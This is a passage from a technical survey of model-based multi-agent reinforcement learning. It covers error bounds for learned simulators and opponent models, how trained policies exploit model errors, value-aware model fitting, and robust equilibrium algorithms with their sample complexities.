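Suppose that, in the example with the smaller errors, one of the two opponent models has an error of 0.02 instead of 0.002. At k = 22, the bound rises from 4.2 to 12.5. The best length is now zero, with a bound of 6.4, so one poor model removes the benefit of using the good ones.

AORPO avoids this by giving each opponent model its own rollout length:

nⱼ = k × (smallest opponent-model error)/(error of model j), rounded down

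For the first nⱼ steps of each rollout, the learner uses its model of agent j. For the rest, it sends the simulated state to the real agent j and requests an action. In the example, the good model runs for all 22 steps and the poor one for two, which lowers the bound to 4.5 but requires 20 requests to the real agent in every rollout. The method therefore needs agents that will report how they would act in simulated states, which a competitor is unlikely to do. In competitive tests, Zhang and colleagues let agents query only their own teammates.

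The rule compares the opponent models only with one another, so if all of them have an error of 0.3, it shortens no agent's simulated part. AORPO can also overestimate the errors when actions are discrete, because it samples an action from the model and counts how often this differs from the real agent's action. If an agent chooses between two actions at random with equal probability, even a perfect model will be wrong half the time, and AORPO would then shorten that agent's simulated part.

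Zhang and colleagues tested AORPO in small simulated worlds where two or three agents cooperate to reach landmarks. It reached the same final performance as methods without a learned model, in fewer environment steps. In a task where the other agents were hard to predict, it also sent them fewer requests overall, because faster learning made up for the requests sent during simulation. Rollouts grew from one step to between six and ten during training, well below the 22 steps in the example.

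In a pursuit game against three predators trained by a method without a learned model, a prey trained with AORPO scored −25.7 on average, while a prey trained by the predators' method scored −74.9. Against predators trained with AORPO, the two prey scored almost the same, −45.7 for the AORPO prey and −47.8 for the other.

The learner could also query the real agents first and switch to the models later, which gives the models' mistakes less time to compound. This order had a smaller theoretical error than starting with the models and, in rollouts longer than 15 steps, a smaller measured error. But policies learned faster with the models first, for rollouts of both 10 and 20 steps, so a smaller error bound does not always mean better training data.

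Zhang and colleagues also prove that AORPO converges to an equilibrium, but only if all the learned models become exact and every one-step game that arises during learning has a special kind of equilibrium, such as one that gives all agents their highest possible payoff at once. The junction game, where each robot would rather be the one that goes, has no such equilibrium.

### Local models that affect one another

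Many methods for cooperative teams divide the simulator differently, giving each agent a local model that predicts its next observation. The local models share information, so an error in one can spread to others. If robot A's model places robot A in the wrong aisle, robot B's model receives that wrong position as input at the next step.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Models as Agents*, bound the value gap without replacing each step's error by the largest one. If dₜ is the team's total prediction error at step t of a simulated run, the model's part of the gap is at most

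(1/(1−γ)) × (γd₁ + γ²d₂ + γ³d₃ + …)

Suppose γ = 0.95 and the error is 0.001 for the first ten steps and 0.02 after that. This bound is then 4.7 out of a possible 20, compared with 7.6 if we use 0.02 for every step.

The formula suggests that a slightly worse prediction now can be worthwhile if it leads to states where later predictions are better. The paper's method, MAG, uses this idea. At each step it samples many possible continuations from the local models, estimates the total prediction error along each, and keeps the next observation from the continuation with the lowest total.

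When real data were scarce, MAG won more often than MAMBA, the method it extends, on eight StarCraft combat maps. Wu and colleagues compared prediction errors on only one map, where MAG's were slightly larger than MAMBA's for the first two steps and smaller afterwards. They estimated these errors with a neural network because the true transition probabilities were unavailable.

MAG's selection step could also distort the simulation. If a rare jam leads to states that the models predict badly, MAG will tend to discard the continuations that contain the jam. The simulated runs would then look more accurate but have jams less often than in reality. The StarCraft results don't show how much this matters, because they measure win rates and not whether rare events occur as often in simulation as in reality.

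### Recent world models

Newer work continues to combine learned models with short rollouts, but only some of it comes with a bound. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains a team to keep a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The policy learns only from costs predicted by the model, while the limit applies to real costs. With γ = 0.99 and 14 simulated steps, the two can differ by at most

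13.1 × (cost prediction error) + 83.2 × (largest cost per step) × (transition error)

If the cost is at most 1 per step and both errors are 0.01, the difference is at most 0.96 out of a possible 13.1. For a run of unlimited length, the factor would be 9,900 instead of 83.2. The bound is much tighter here because it covers only 14 steps. It doesn't limit the costs after that.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) applies the simulation lemma to a model learned from recorded demonstrations. The resulting bound covers any policy and depends on how often the demonstrations visit states where agents have to coordinate. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), which is not specific to multi-agent settings, shows that the error in the predicted return can grow with the square of the rollout length, even when the environment doesn't amplify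 small errors.

Wang and Meger (2026), in *Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings*, report only test results. Their method, MMSA, won an average of 93% of games on the standard StarCraft maps, compared with 63% for MAMBA and 57% for MAG. On a harder version with random starting positions, MMSA won 81%, the same as the best method without a learned model, and three-step rollouts worked better than rollouts of one, two or ten steps. Training and testing used the same game, so the results measure how well MMSA learns but not how much performance a policy loses in a different environment.

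### Memory and private information

The opponent models described so far predict an action from the current state only. They fail if the other agent's actions also depend on past events. For example, a robot that takes a detour after being blocked twice will behave differently in the same position depending on how often it has been blocked. The models also fail if the agent's actions depend on information the learner cannot see, such as the agent's destination.

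We can handle both cases by treating the learner's whole history of observations and actions as the state. If the other agents' policies are fixed, this history and the learner's next action determine the probabilities of its next observation. When another robot's destination is hidden, the correct prediction averages over the possible destinations, weighting each by its probability given what the learner has seen. The simulation lemma then applies as before, with d as the error in predicting the next observation from the history.

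The difficulty is the number of histories. With ten observations and five actions, there are about 780 billion possible histories after seven steps. Almost none of them will appear in the data twice, so a neural network has to generalise from similar histories, and its accuracy on new ones is hard to check.

### Training against a simulated user

Dialogue is a natural case for this approach, because a user's reply depends on the whole conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, study language models that learn by talking to a simulated user, which is another language model. For a conversation of H turns, they show that

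|V − V̂| ≤ R_max × Σ (H−i)δᵢ

where i runs from 0 to H−1, R_max is the largest size of a reward, and δᵢ is the L1 distance between the real and the simulated user's replies at turn i. With rewards between 0 and 1 and total variation errors dᵢ, this becomes Σ (H−i)dᵢ. As in the simulation lemma for tasks of fixed length, early errors have more weight.

For seven turns with an error of 0.05 per turn, the bound is 1.4 out of 7. In the experiments, however, the only reward came at the end of the conversation. The bound is then the sum of the per-turn errors, 0.35 out of 1, and it grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than to its square.

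Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to tutor students in mathematics and to help users edit documents. They compared training on fixed conversations with training against two simulated users. One was an ordinary language model instructed to act as a user. The other was the same model after further training on recorded conversations, a step they call calibration.

| Training method | Mathematics, correct answers | Editing, similarity to the target text |
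|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Uncalibrated simulated user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Calibrated simulated user | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The clearest result is in editing, where training against the uncalibrated user made the model worse than no training, but training against the calibrated user made it better. In mathematics, calibration's advantage was 2.2 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.4 across the three runs with the uncalibrated user.

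A much larger language model played the "human" user in these tests, which involved no people. The same model had produced the conversations used for calibration, and it also judged the answers in mathematics. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a simulated user should resemble the user in the test, but it doesn't show how closely either resembles a person.

The calibration conversations were also with the original assistant, before its training, whereas the errors in the bound are averages over conversations between the real user and the trained assistant. If training makes the assistant ask new kinds of questions, the simulated user has to answer them without examples of how a real user does. Checking its accuracy on those questions requires conversations between the trained assistant and real users.

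### When the other agents change

The assumption that fails most easily is that the other agents will keep the policies the learner modelled. A change from one fixed policy to another is the easier case. If a software update changes a robot's action probabilities by at most b in any state, the error in the learner's model of that robot rises by at most b, and the bound for a full run rises by at most b/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.95, a change of 0.01 raises the bound by at most 4, where the maximum return is 20. The company can measure the change from new logs and retrain the model.

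The situation is different if the other agent changes *because of* the policy that the company deploys. Take a repeated game in which the learner and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the learner earns 1 when the choices match. In the logs the opponent chose heads 60% of the time, and the model has learned this frequency exactly. The best policy in the model is to choose heads every time, which is worth 12 when γ = 0.95. But if the opponent notices after ten rounds and chooses tails from then on, the policy is worth only 4.8. Choosing heads or tails with equal probability would have been worth 10 whatever the opponent did.

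The opponent model had no error on the old data. More of the same data would not have helped, because the opponent had never faced a player who always chose heads. The opponent-model error in the bound depends on the policy that the learner chooses, so an error measured before deployment may no longer apply.

A history-based model can sometimes predict how an opponent adapts. If the opponent follows a fixed rule, such as switching strategies after it loses six of the last ten rounds, that rule is a policy that depends on the history. The model can learn it if the logs contain enough histories in which the opponent switched. Adaptation is much harder to learn when the other agents are companies that retrain their robots every few months, because each retraining provides only one example of how they respond, and the next one may use a different method.

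AORPO handles changing agents during training by refitting its opponent models to the latest data. After deployment, this works only if the company keeps collecting data and updating its policy, and the other agents may respond to each update. An equilibrium policy gives the other agents less reason to change, but only if they are already playing their parts of the same equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner can instead choose the policy with the highest guaranteed value, which doesn't require a model of the opponent's behaviour.

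## Model errors that a trained policy exploits

Even if the other agents never change, a model's error on recorded data may be a poor guide to how well a policy trained in the model will perform. Training selects policies that score well in the model, and a policy can do so just by reaching states where the model's predictions are too favourable. Researchers call this model exploitation or simulator exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of planning with learned models.

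Suppose a team of robots earns a reward of 0.5 per step on its usual routes, which gives a value of 50 with γ = 0.99. The robots can also squeeze through a narrow gap, and can repeat this at every step. It earns nothing, but the model gives it a reward of 1. This manoeuvre makes up one step in 10,000 in the logs, and the model is exact everywhere else. The average reward error on the logs is therefore 0.0001, and the model overestimates the logged policy's value by only 0.01. The best policy in the same model squeezes through the gap at every step, 10,000 times as often as the logged policy. Its predicted value is 100, but its true value is 0.

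If the model had undervalued the manoeuvre, the trained policy would have avoided it. Training therefore tends to select policies whose value the model overestimates, even when the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose 100 policies are all worth 50, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the model's 100 estimates will be about 62.5 on average.

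In a simulated robot-arm task from *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained in a fixed learned model chose grasps that missed a cube, because the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The researchers ran the planner, added its failures to the model's training data and retrained the model. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one type of learned model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

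Exploitation isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the planner planned only a few steps ahead and replanned at every step.

### Accurate models that rank policies wrongly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, altered only the last layer of a network trained to model a pole balanced on a cart. They searched for parameters that would make the resulting controller worse without making the predictions less accurate. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. Ordinary training wouldn't search for such a model, but a high likelihood doesn't rule it out.

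*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true order is the reverse. For finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or either the model or the true environment gives every policy the same value. This remains true if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

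The reversed policies may differ very little in value, so the paper also studies reversals in which both differences exceed some ε. Such a reversal requires a value gap above ε for at least one of the two policies, so Lobel and Parr's tight bound gives an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), within which none can occur. With d = 0.01, this horizon is 11 steps for ε = 1 and about 25 for ε = 5. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/d).

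### How one error can make a simulator useless

Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, studies how much real experience a simulator can save. In one example, a robot faces a row of obstacles with a single open gate, and the reward lies behind it. The simulator is exact except at one state and action, where it shows the gate as closed. The robot can't use the simulator to find the gate, so it has to try the obstacles one by one, as it would without a simulator. Jiang proves that a single such error at an unknown location can make the required number of real runs grow with the number of states in the worst case.

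Underestimates like this one are hard to correct because training in the simulator gives a policy no incentive to approach the gate. If the simulator shows a gate that doesn't exist, the trained policy runs into the obstacle there and reveals the error. But if the simulator also shows the real gate as closed, correcting the false gate leaves that second error in place, and the simulator is still useless.

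Jiang's condition for a helpful simulator is therefore that its optimal value is at least the true one and stays so after we correct any subset of its errors. A simulator that shows the real gate and several false ones meets this condition. The learner can then repeat three steps:

1. Find the best policy in the simulator and run it in the real environment.
2. Accept the policy if its real return is close to the prediction.
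3. Otherwise, collect data along its path and correct the transitions that have enough records.

For tasks of H steps with a total reward of at most 1, this takes about X²H⁴/ε³ real runs, regardless of the total number of states. Here X is the number of state-action pairs where the simulator is wrong, and ε is the permitted loss. If the simulator's code cannot be changed, the learner can end a simulated run whenever it reaches a transition known to be wrong. This lowers H⁴ to H² but gives up any reward beyond that transition.

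With five wrong combinations, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formulas for the two guarantees give 250 million and 2.5 million runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first method counts a transition as wrong if its total variation error exceeds ε/(10H²), here 0.0001, so the simulator must be almost perfect for all other combinations. The learner must also alternate between the simulator and reality. Jiang proves that no method can give such a guarantee if it chooses how to collect all its real data without consulting the simulator, even when the simulator meets the condition.

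The closed gate is a very large error in one place. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) instead assumes that the error is small everywhere. The model then saves samples by ruling out actions that look worse than the best one by a large enough margin. If the error is at most d in total variation, that margin is about 4d/(1−γ)². For d = 0.001, it is 0.4 out of a maximum value of 10 when γ = 0.9, but 40 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, where few actions are likely to look that bad. If the best action leads by more than the margin in every state, the model's optimal policy is also optimal in reality. If all actions look equally good, the model saves essentially no samples.

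### Fitting the model to its use

Only some model errors affect decisions, so a designer can train the model to avoid those. Value-aware model learning penalises errors in the expected value of the next state instead of errors in the next state's probability distribution. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand, 2020) fits the model to how a particular type of planner will use it.

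The designer has to decide which policies and value functions the model must get right. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows that fewer models qualify as these sets grow, until only the true one is left. For a single agent, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves that a model need only have the right value for every deterministic policy to lead to an optimal policy. Leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it.

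The usual way to estimate the value error is to sample a next state from the model and square the difference between its value and that of the actual next state. This is flawed when the model is random. At the junction, where the two values differ by 1 and the path is clear 80% of the time, a perfect model's sample differs from the real outcome 32% of the time, because the two are drawn independently. A model that always predicts "clear" is wrong only 20% of the time, so it has the lower loss, even though it never predicts a blockage.

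In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem affects a family of losses, including the one used by MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and video games. They correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's predicted values. In the example, the perfect model's corrected loss is 0.16 and the other model's is 0.20. The problem doesn't arise with deterministic models, which MuZero uses.

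### Minimising the largest value gap

A value-aware model may still be wrong about the policy that training turns to next. Dann, Mansour and Mohri, in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore look for the model whose largest value gap over a set of policies Π is as small as possible:

minimise over models M̂: the largest value, over policies π in Π, of | V(π; M) − V(π; M̂) |

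They place this goal in a hierarchy of four, from the strictest to the weakest:

- **Trajectory matching:** whole simulated runs have nearly the same probabilities as real ones, whatever the policy.
- **One-step matching:** the model predicts the next state accurately wherever relevant policies go.
- **Policy-value matching:** every policy in Π has nearly the right value.
- **Optimal-value matching:** only the best attainable value is right.

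Their objective is policy-value matching. If a television in the background shows static, trajectory matching requires the model to reproduce the static, but policy-value matching does not. Optimal-value matching is too weak, because a model can have the right optimal value even if its best route is wrong.

A model can have the right value for every deterministic policy but the wrong value for a randomised one. Dann and colleagues also state that this cannot happen, but Grimm and colleagues had already published a counterexample. The mistake matters in games because equilibrium policies are often randomised. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, player 2 pays player 1 one unit and the game ends. If not, they play again. A model that wrongly ends the game after a mismatch still has the right value for every deterministic joint policy, 1 for a match and 0 for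 a mismatch. But at equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.91 to player 1 in the true game and 0.5 in the model.

Their first guarantee comes from a repeated contest. In each of T rounds, an adversary picks a policy, and the learner picks a model and pays a loss that measures how badly the model predicts that policy's transitions. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. In the convention used here, the average value gap is at most

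γ/(1−γ)² × √((K + regret/T)/2)

where K is that best model's average KL divergence from the true transitions. With a good learning rule, regret/T shrinks to zero and only K remains. (The published theorem has the whole loss in place of K. That includes the environment's own randomness, so even a perfect model of the junction gets a bound of 45 out of 10. Keeping a term that the proof drops removes this excess.) The guarantee covers only the policies the adversary played, so it depends on how well the adversary searches.

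Because searching all policies is expensive, Dann and colleagues replace the adversary with a critic, a network that learns to tell real next states from simulated ones. Its success measures the model's average total variation error d̄ on the data, apart from some error e that it misses. If no policy in Π visits any state and action more than C times as often as the data do, every value gap is at most

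γC(d̄ + e)/(1−γ)²

The paper's occupancies sum to 1/(1−γ), so its coverage constant κ equals C/(1−γ). For the robots that learned to squeeze through the gap, C is 10,000, so a low average error does not guarantee the policy's performance.

### Model error as a reward

To reduce C, the learner needs data from the policies that might exploit the model, which aren't known in advance. Dann and colleagues find these policies with their Error-MDP, which has the true environment's transitions but uses the model's one-step error at each state and action, measured by the Wasserstein distance, as the reward. A policy that earns a high return in the Error-MDP visits many states and actions where the model is wrong. If the model's values change by at most L_V per unit of distance, every policy's value gap is at most γL_V times the highest attainable return in the Error-MDP.

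The theorem proves only an upper bound, although the paper calls this a duality. The bound can be loose. If a model leaves out the television's static, for example, an agent could collect a large error reward by watching the screen, even though the static doesn't affect any policy's value. To give the exact value gap, the reward would have to be the one-step error in *value*. That error depends on the policy being evaluated, so finding the worst policy isn't an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

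In practice, the algorithm trains a critic, a model and a data-collecting policy in turn. The policy's reward is the critic's error score plus the task reward, which keeps the search near states that a competent policy would reach.

The first main experiment measured prediction error in five simulated control tasks with 3 to 23 state variables. The initial data contained few examples from sensitive regions, such as where a foot hits the ground or a joint reaches its limit. The table gives the average errors over five runs, first for an ordinary model and then for the new method.

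| Task | Error everywhere | Error in sensitive regions | Reduction in sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 → 0.076 | 0.178 → 0.081 | 2.20 times |
| Reacher | 0.108 → 0.080 | 0.154 → 0.100 | 1.55 times |
| Hopper | 0.100 → 0.068 | 0.140 → 0.075 | 1.86 times |
| Swimmer | 0.282 → 0.184 | 0.383 → 0.205 | 1.86 times |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 → 0.134 | 0.235 → 0.135 | 1.74 times |

The ordinary model learned only from the biased initial data, while the new method could collect more samples where it found errors. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of choosing samples well from the benefit of having new samples.

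A second experiment was fairer in this respect, because both methods took a million steps in the target environment, which was itself a physics simulation. The baseline collected data with a policy that pursued only the task reward. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each learned simulator and tested it in the target environment. The policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained with the baseline failed in three. The new method's implementation fits its final simulator to the collected data by ordinary maximum likelihood, so the improvement seems to come more from the choice of data than from a new way of fitting the model.

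### From one agent to a game

All these results concern a single agent. They apply directly to a cooperative team with one planner if Π contains joint policies and C is measured over joint actions. The extension below to agents with different goals is an inference from the simulation lemma and the equilibrium argument, not a published theorem.

That argument requires a small value gap for the trained joint policy π̂ and for every joint policy in which one agent deviates from it. Minimising the largest value gap over Π therefore limits the equilibrium gap only if Π contains all of these joint policies and the objective covers each agent's own reward. In the example of the two robots that always waited at the junction, the faulty model would have a largest value gap of zero if Π contained only "both wait".

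Nobody knows π̂ before training, so Π must include every joint policy the planner might choose, along with all unilateral deviations. Once the planner has chosen a joint policy, only that policy and the unilateral deviations from it need checking. A designer could therefore alternate between planning and checking, and collect new data wherever they find an error.

The checks have to include deviations that look bad in the model. Running π̂ exposes overestimates of its own value, but it doesn't reveal that the model undervalues a deviation, because π̂ doesn't take that deviation. For a single agent, such an error means a missed opportunity. In a game, another agent may discover the deviation and use it, which can also lower the returns of the agents that keep to π̂.

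The Error-MDP suggests a way to search for these errors. Hold the other agents to π̂ and train agent i to maximise the discounted sum of the model's total variation errors. This is an ordinary single-agent problem. Let E be the highest sum that any agent can reach. If the rewards are exact, π̂ and all unilateral deviations have value gaps of at most γE/(1−γ), so

Gap(π̂) ≤ 2γE/(1−γ) + η

where η is again the planning error. With γ = 0.9, E = 0.05 and exact planning, the equilibrium gap is at most 0.9 out of 10. The bound doesn't require the model to be accurate in states that no single agent can reach by deviating. However, the designer has to estimate the errors from real data, and a search that stops too early will make E look too small. The other agents also have to keep playing π̂ in the real environment during the search. A warehouse operator can arrange this for its own robots, but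 probably not for a competitor's.

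## Planning for the worst environment in an uncertainty set

Some model error remains even after careful checking. Robust planning accounts for it during training, as the worst-case method for connected cars did. It searches for a joint policy that performs well in the worst environment of an uncertainty set, a collection of environments that the designer specifies.

Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, give each agent i its own set Uᵢ around a central model, which may be a simulator or an estimate from data. The set contains every environment whose transition probabilities, for each state and joint action, lie within a total variation distance σᵢ of those in the central model. The number σᵢ is the set's radius. In the resulting robust Markov game, each agent judges a joint policy by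 its robust value:

Vᵢ^rob(π) = the smallest Vᵢ(π; M′) over all environments M′ in Uᵢ

In a robust equilibrium, no agent can increase its robust value by a unilateral deviation.

As with the cars, if the true game M belongs to Uᵢ, agent i's true value is at least its robust value. This guarantee assumes that the rewards are correct and that the other agents follow their parts of π, because only the transitions vary within Uᵢ.

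The simulation lemma also gives a lower bound on the true value, but it is applied after ordinary planning has chosen a policy, and it subtracts the largest loss that an error of size d could cause under any policy. Robust planning computes the worst case for each policy and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. At the junction with γ = 0.9, the model's value is 9.1. With a radius of 0.1, the worst environment has a clear path 80% of the time instead of 90%, so the robust value is 8.2, which is also the true value. The simulation lemma guarantees only 0.1 in its classical form and 4.4 in its tight form.

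Robust planning doesn't similarly improve the equilibrium gap. Suppose one route is worth 50 to an agent in every environment in the set, while another is worth between 40 and 80. The agent takes the first route at a robust equilibrium, but could gain 30 by switching if the second is truly worth 80. In general, an agent's gain from a deviation is at most the difference between the deviation's true and robust values. The true and worst environments are each within σ of the central model, so they are within 2σ of each other. The simulation lemma then limits the gain to 2γσ/(1−γ)², which is also the bound for ordinary planning with a transition error of σ.

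### One step of worst-case planning

Ordinary planning works backwards from the expected value of the next state. Robust planning instead uses the lowest expected value under any model in the uncertainty set. Researchers call this the robust backup and describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent called nature.

Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 9. With a radius of 0.1, the worst environment in the uncertainty set shifts a probability of 0.1 from the good state to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected value falls to 8.

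With more than two states, nature takes probability from the best states first and gives it to the worst. A planner can find the result by searching over a single number α:

robust backup = the largest value, over α, of E(min(V, α)) − σ(α − V_min)

Here V is the value of the next state, V_min is the lowest value of any state, and the expectation uses the central model. In the example, α = 10 gives 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

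This method assumes that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and joint action, an assumption known as rectangularity. Without it, planning can be NP-hard even for one agent, as Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*. But rectangularity can make the uncertainty set too large. Suppose a robot has to pass through two aisles, and exactly one of them, we don't know which, has a leak that blocks it 10% of the time. The robot gets through 90% of the time whichever aisle has the leak. A rectangular set that includes both possibilities also includes an environment with leaks in both aisles, where the robot gets through only 81% of the time.

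The worst environment may also differ between agents, so a two-player zero-sum game usually stops being zero-sum when the players plan robustly. Suppose two possible next states are worth 10 and 0 to player 1 and, after adding a constant, 0 and 10 to player 2. If a joint action leads to each state half the time and σ = 0.1, each player's robust backup is 4, for a total of 8. If another joint action always leads to the first state, the backups are 9 and 0, for a total of 9. Because the total depends on the joint action, one player's gain is not always the other's loss.

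### DR-NVI

Shi and colleagues' algorithm, distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI), finds a robust equilibrium for games of H steps in four stages:

1. Draw the same number of next states from a generative model for every step, state and joint action, and estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
2. Start at the last step and work backwards. For each agent, state and joint action, add the reward to the robust backup of the agent's next-state values.
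3. Treat the results in each state as the payoff table of a one-step game and compute an equilibrium. This can be a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.
4. Use each agent's expected payoff at this equilibrium as its value for the state, and go back one step.

Let D be the smaller of H and 1/σ, where σ is the smallest radius of any agent. To find a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε in robust value, DR-NVI needs about

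S H³ D (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ)/ε²

samples in total, for ε up to √D. Shi and colleagues also prove that, with this kind of fixed sampling plan, no algorithm can succeed in every game with fewer than about S H³ D A_max/ε² samples, where A_max is the largest number of actions of any one agent. The two bounds differ only in how they depend on the action counts, but this difference can be enormous. With 100 states, ten steps, five actions per agent, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the upper bound for two agents is 25 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten agents it is about 10 trillion, while the lower bound is 5 million in both cases.

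Robustness doesn't increase this sample bound and can lower it, because each robust backup multiplies the range of next-state values by 1−σ. The values can therefore differ by at most 1/σ, however long the game. With H = 100 and σ = 0.1, the range is at most 10 instead of 100, and the bound is ten times lower than for ordinary planning with the same sampling method.

The samples only locate the centre of the set, and cannot show that the real environment lies within σ of it.

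Shi and colleagues use a fishing game to motivate robust equilibria. A fisherman loses their licence after 100 punishments, and one parameter of the environment is 0.049 in city A and 0.051 in city B. The fisherman loses the licence under the ordinary equilibrium computed for city A but is never punished under the one for city B. The robust equilibrium is nearly the same in both cities. But a robust equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium of a game with worst-case payoffs, so in other games it can still change sharply after a small change in the model.

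### Changing the set to avoid joint actions

DR-NVI samples every joint action because the worst-case transition probabilities are chosen separately for each one. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) use a different uncertainty set in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For each of an agent's own actions, they average the transition probabilities over the other agents' actions under their policies, and place one set around this average. They call it a fictitious uncertainty set, and cite experiments in which people also assessed risk after averaging over other players' behaviour.

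Averaging first makes the agents more pessimistic. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the other players are equally likely to move the system to a state worth 0 or 1, and the radius is 0.5. With a separate set for each joint action, the backups are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Nature can shift 0.5 of the probability in each case, but this has no effect in the first because the outcome is already the worst one. If we average first, each state has probability 0.5, and nature can shift all of the good state's probability to the bad one, so the backup is 0.

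The lower bound on the true value still holds with the fictitious set, because if the true transitions are within σ of the central model for every joint action, their averages are too. But the set contains additional environments, which can lower the bound.

The algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, has the agents play each step repeatedly. In every round, it draws a batch of next states for each agent's own actions while the other agents follow their current policies. It then computes the robust backups and makes the better actions more likely. It needs about S H⁶ D (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε⁴ samples in total. For the ten agents above, that is 50 billion samples instead of 10 trillion, but for two agents it is 10 billion instead of 25 million.

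With this change, the algorithm finds only robust coarse correlated equilibria, not Nash equilibria. The definition of these equilibria also differs from DR-NVI's, because it averages robust values over a random choice of joint policies. The two methods therefore solve different games, so their sample counts aren't directly comparable.

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) keeps a separate uncertainty set for each joint action but changes the sets' shape. In its contamination model, the next state follows the central model with probability 1−R, and nature chooses it with probability R. The robust backup is (1−R) times the ordinary expected value plus R times the lowest value. With R = 0.1, the example with values of 10 and 0 gives 8.1. The backup is linear in the transition probabilities, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate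 of it, and averaging over the other agents' actions before or after the backup gives the same result.

With a generative model, their method finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium from about S H³ D (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε² samples, with 1/R replacing 1/σ in D. For the ten agents, that is 50 million samples. Their lower bound replaces the sum of the action counts with the largest one, so for a fixed number of agents the rate is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The method also finds a robust Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Contamination lowers the sum of the players' backups by the same amount for every joint action, so the game remains effectively zero-sum.

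But contamination sets exclude some environments that differ only slightly from the central model. Every environment in the set must give each outcome at least 1−R times its probability in the central model. If a simulator gives a robot a 5% chance of squeezing past an obstacle and the true chance is zero, the total variation error is only 0.05, but the set doesn't contain the true environment unless R = 1.

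### Learning robust equilibria by playing

Without a generative model, the agents must learn from play in a training environment while preparing for a different one. An uncertainty set defined by total variation distance may include outcomes that never occur in training, so the agents cannot find out what would follow them. Farhat and colleagues prove that in some games the total robust regret of any method therefore grows linearly with the number of episodes, so the agents never settle on a robust equilibrium.

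The MORNAVI algorithm therefore assumes that the worst outcomes are known failure states, such as a permanently jammed aisle, which give no reward and which the game cannot leave. It plans with robust backups, adds a bonus for rarely tried joint actions and plays the resulting policy. It finds robust Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibria with about as many samples as DR-NVI, and this number also grows with the product of the agents' action counts.

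Uncertainty sets based on KL divergence don't need this assumption, because they exclude outcomes with zero probability in training. For the same reason, they don't protect against a type of failure that never occurs in training. MORNAVI's sample bound for these sets also contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ when the horizon H is ten steps, although Farhat and colleagues note that it can be replaced with one that depends on the smallest transition probability.

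Counting visits is impractical in large state spaces. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns a robust coarse correlated equilibrium through play when the transitions are linear in d known features of the state and joint action. The algorithm still requires a condition on the lowest values, which serves a similar purpose to the failure states. If there is a separate feature for each combination of state and joint action, d is as large as the number of combinations.

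*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) uses the fictitious sets and gives each agent its own features, which depend on the state and that agent's action. With a generative model, the method finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium from about H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples. That is a trillion samples when d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, regardless of the number of states. Another version learns through play without assuming failure states, but the agents must practise in adversarial environments from the uncertainty set, which is realistic in a simulator with adjustable friction or delays but not in a real warehouse.

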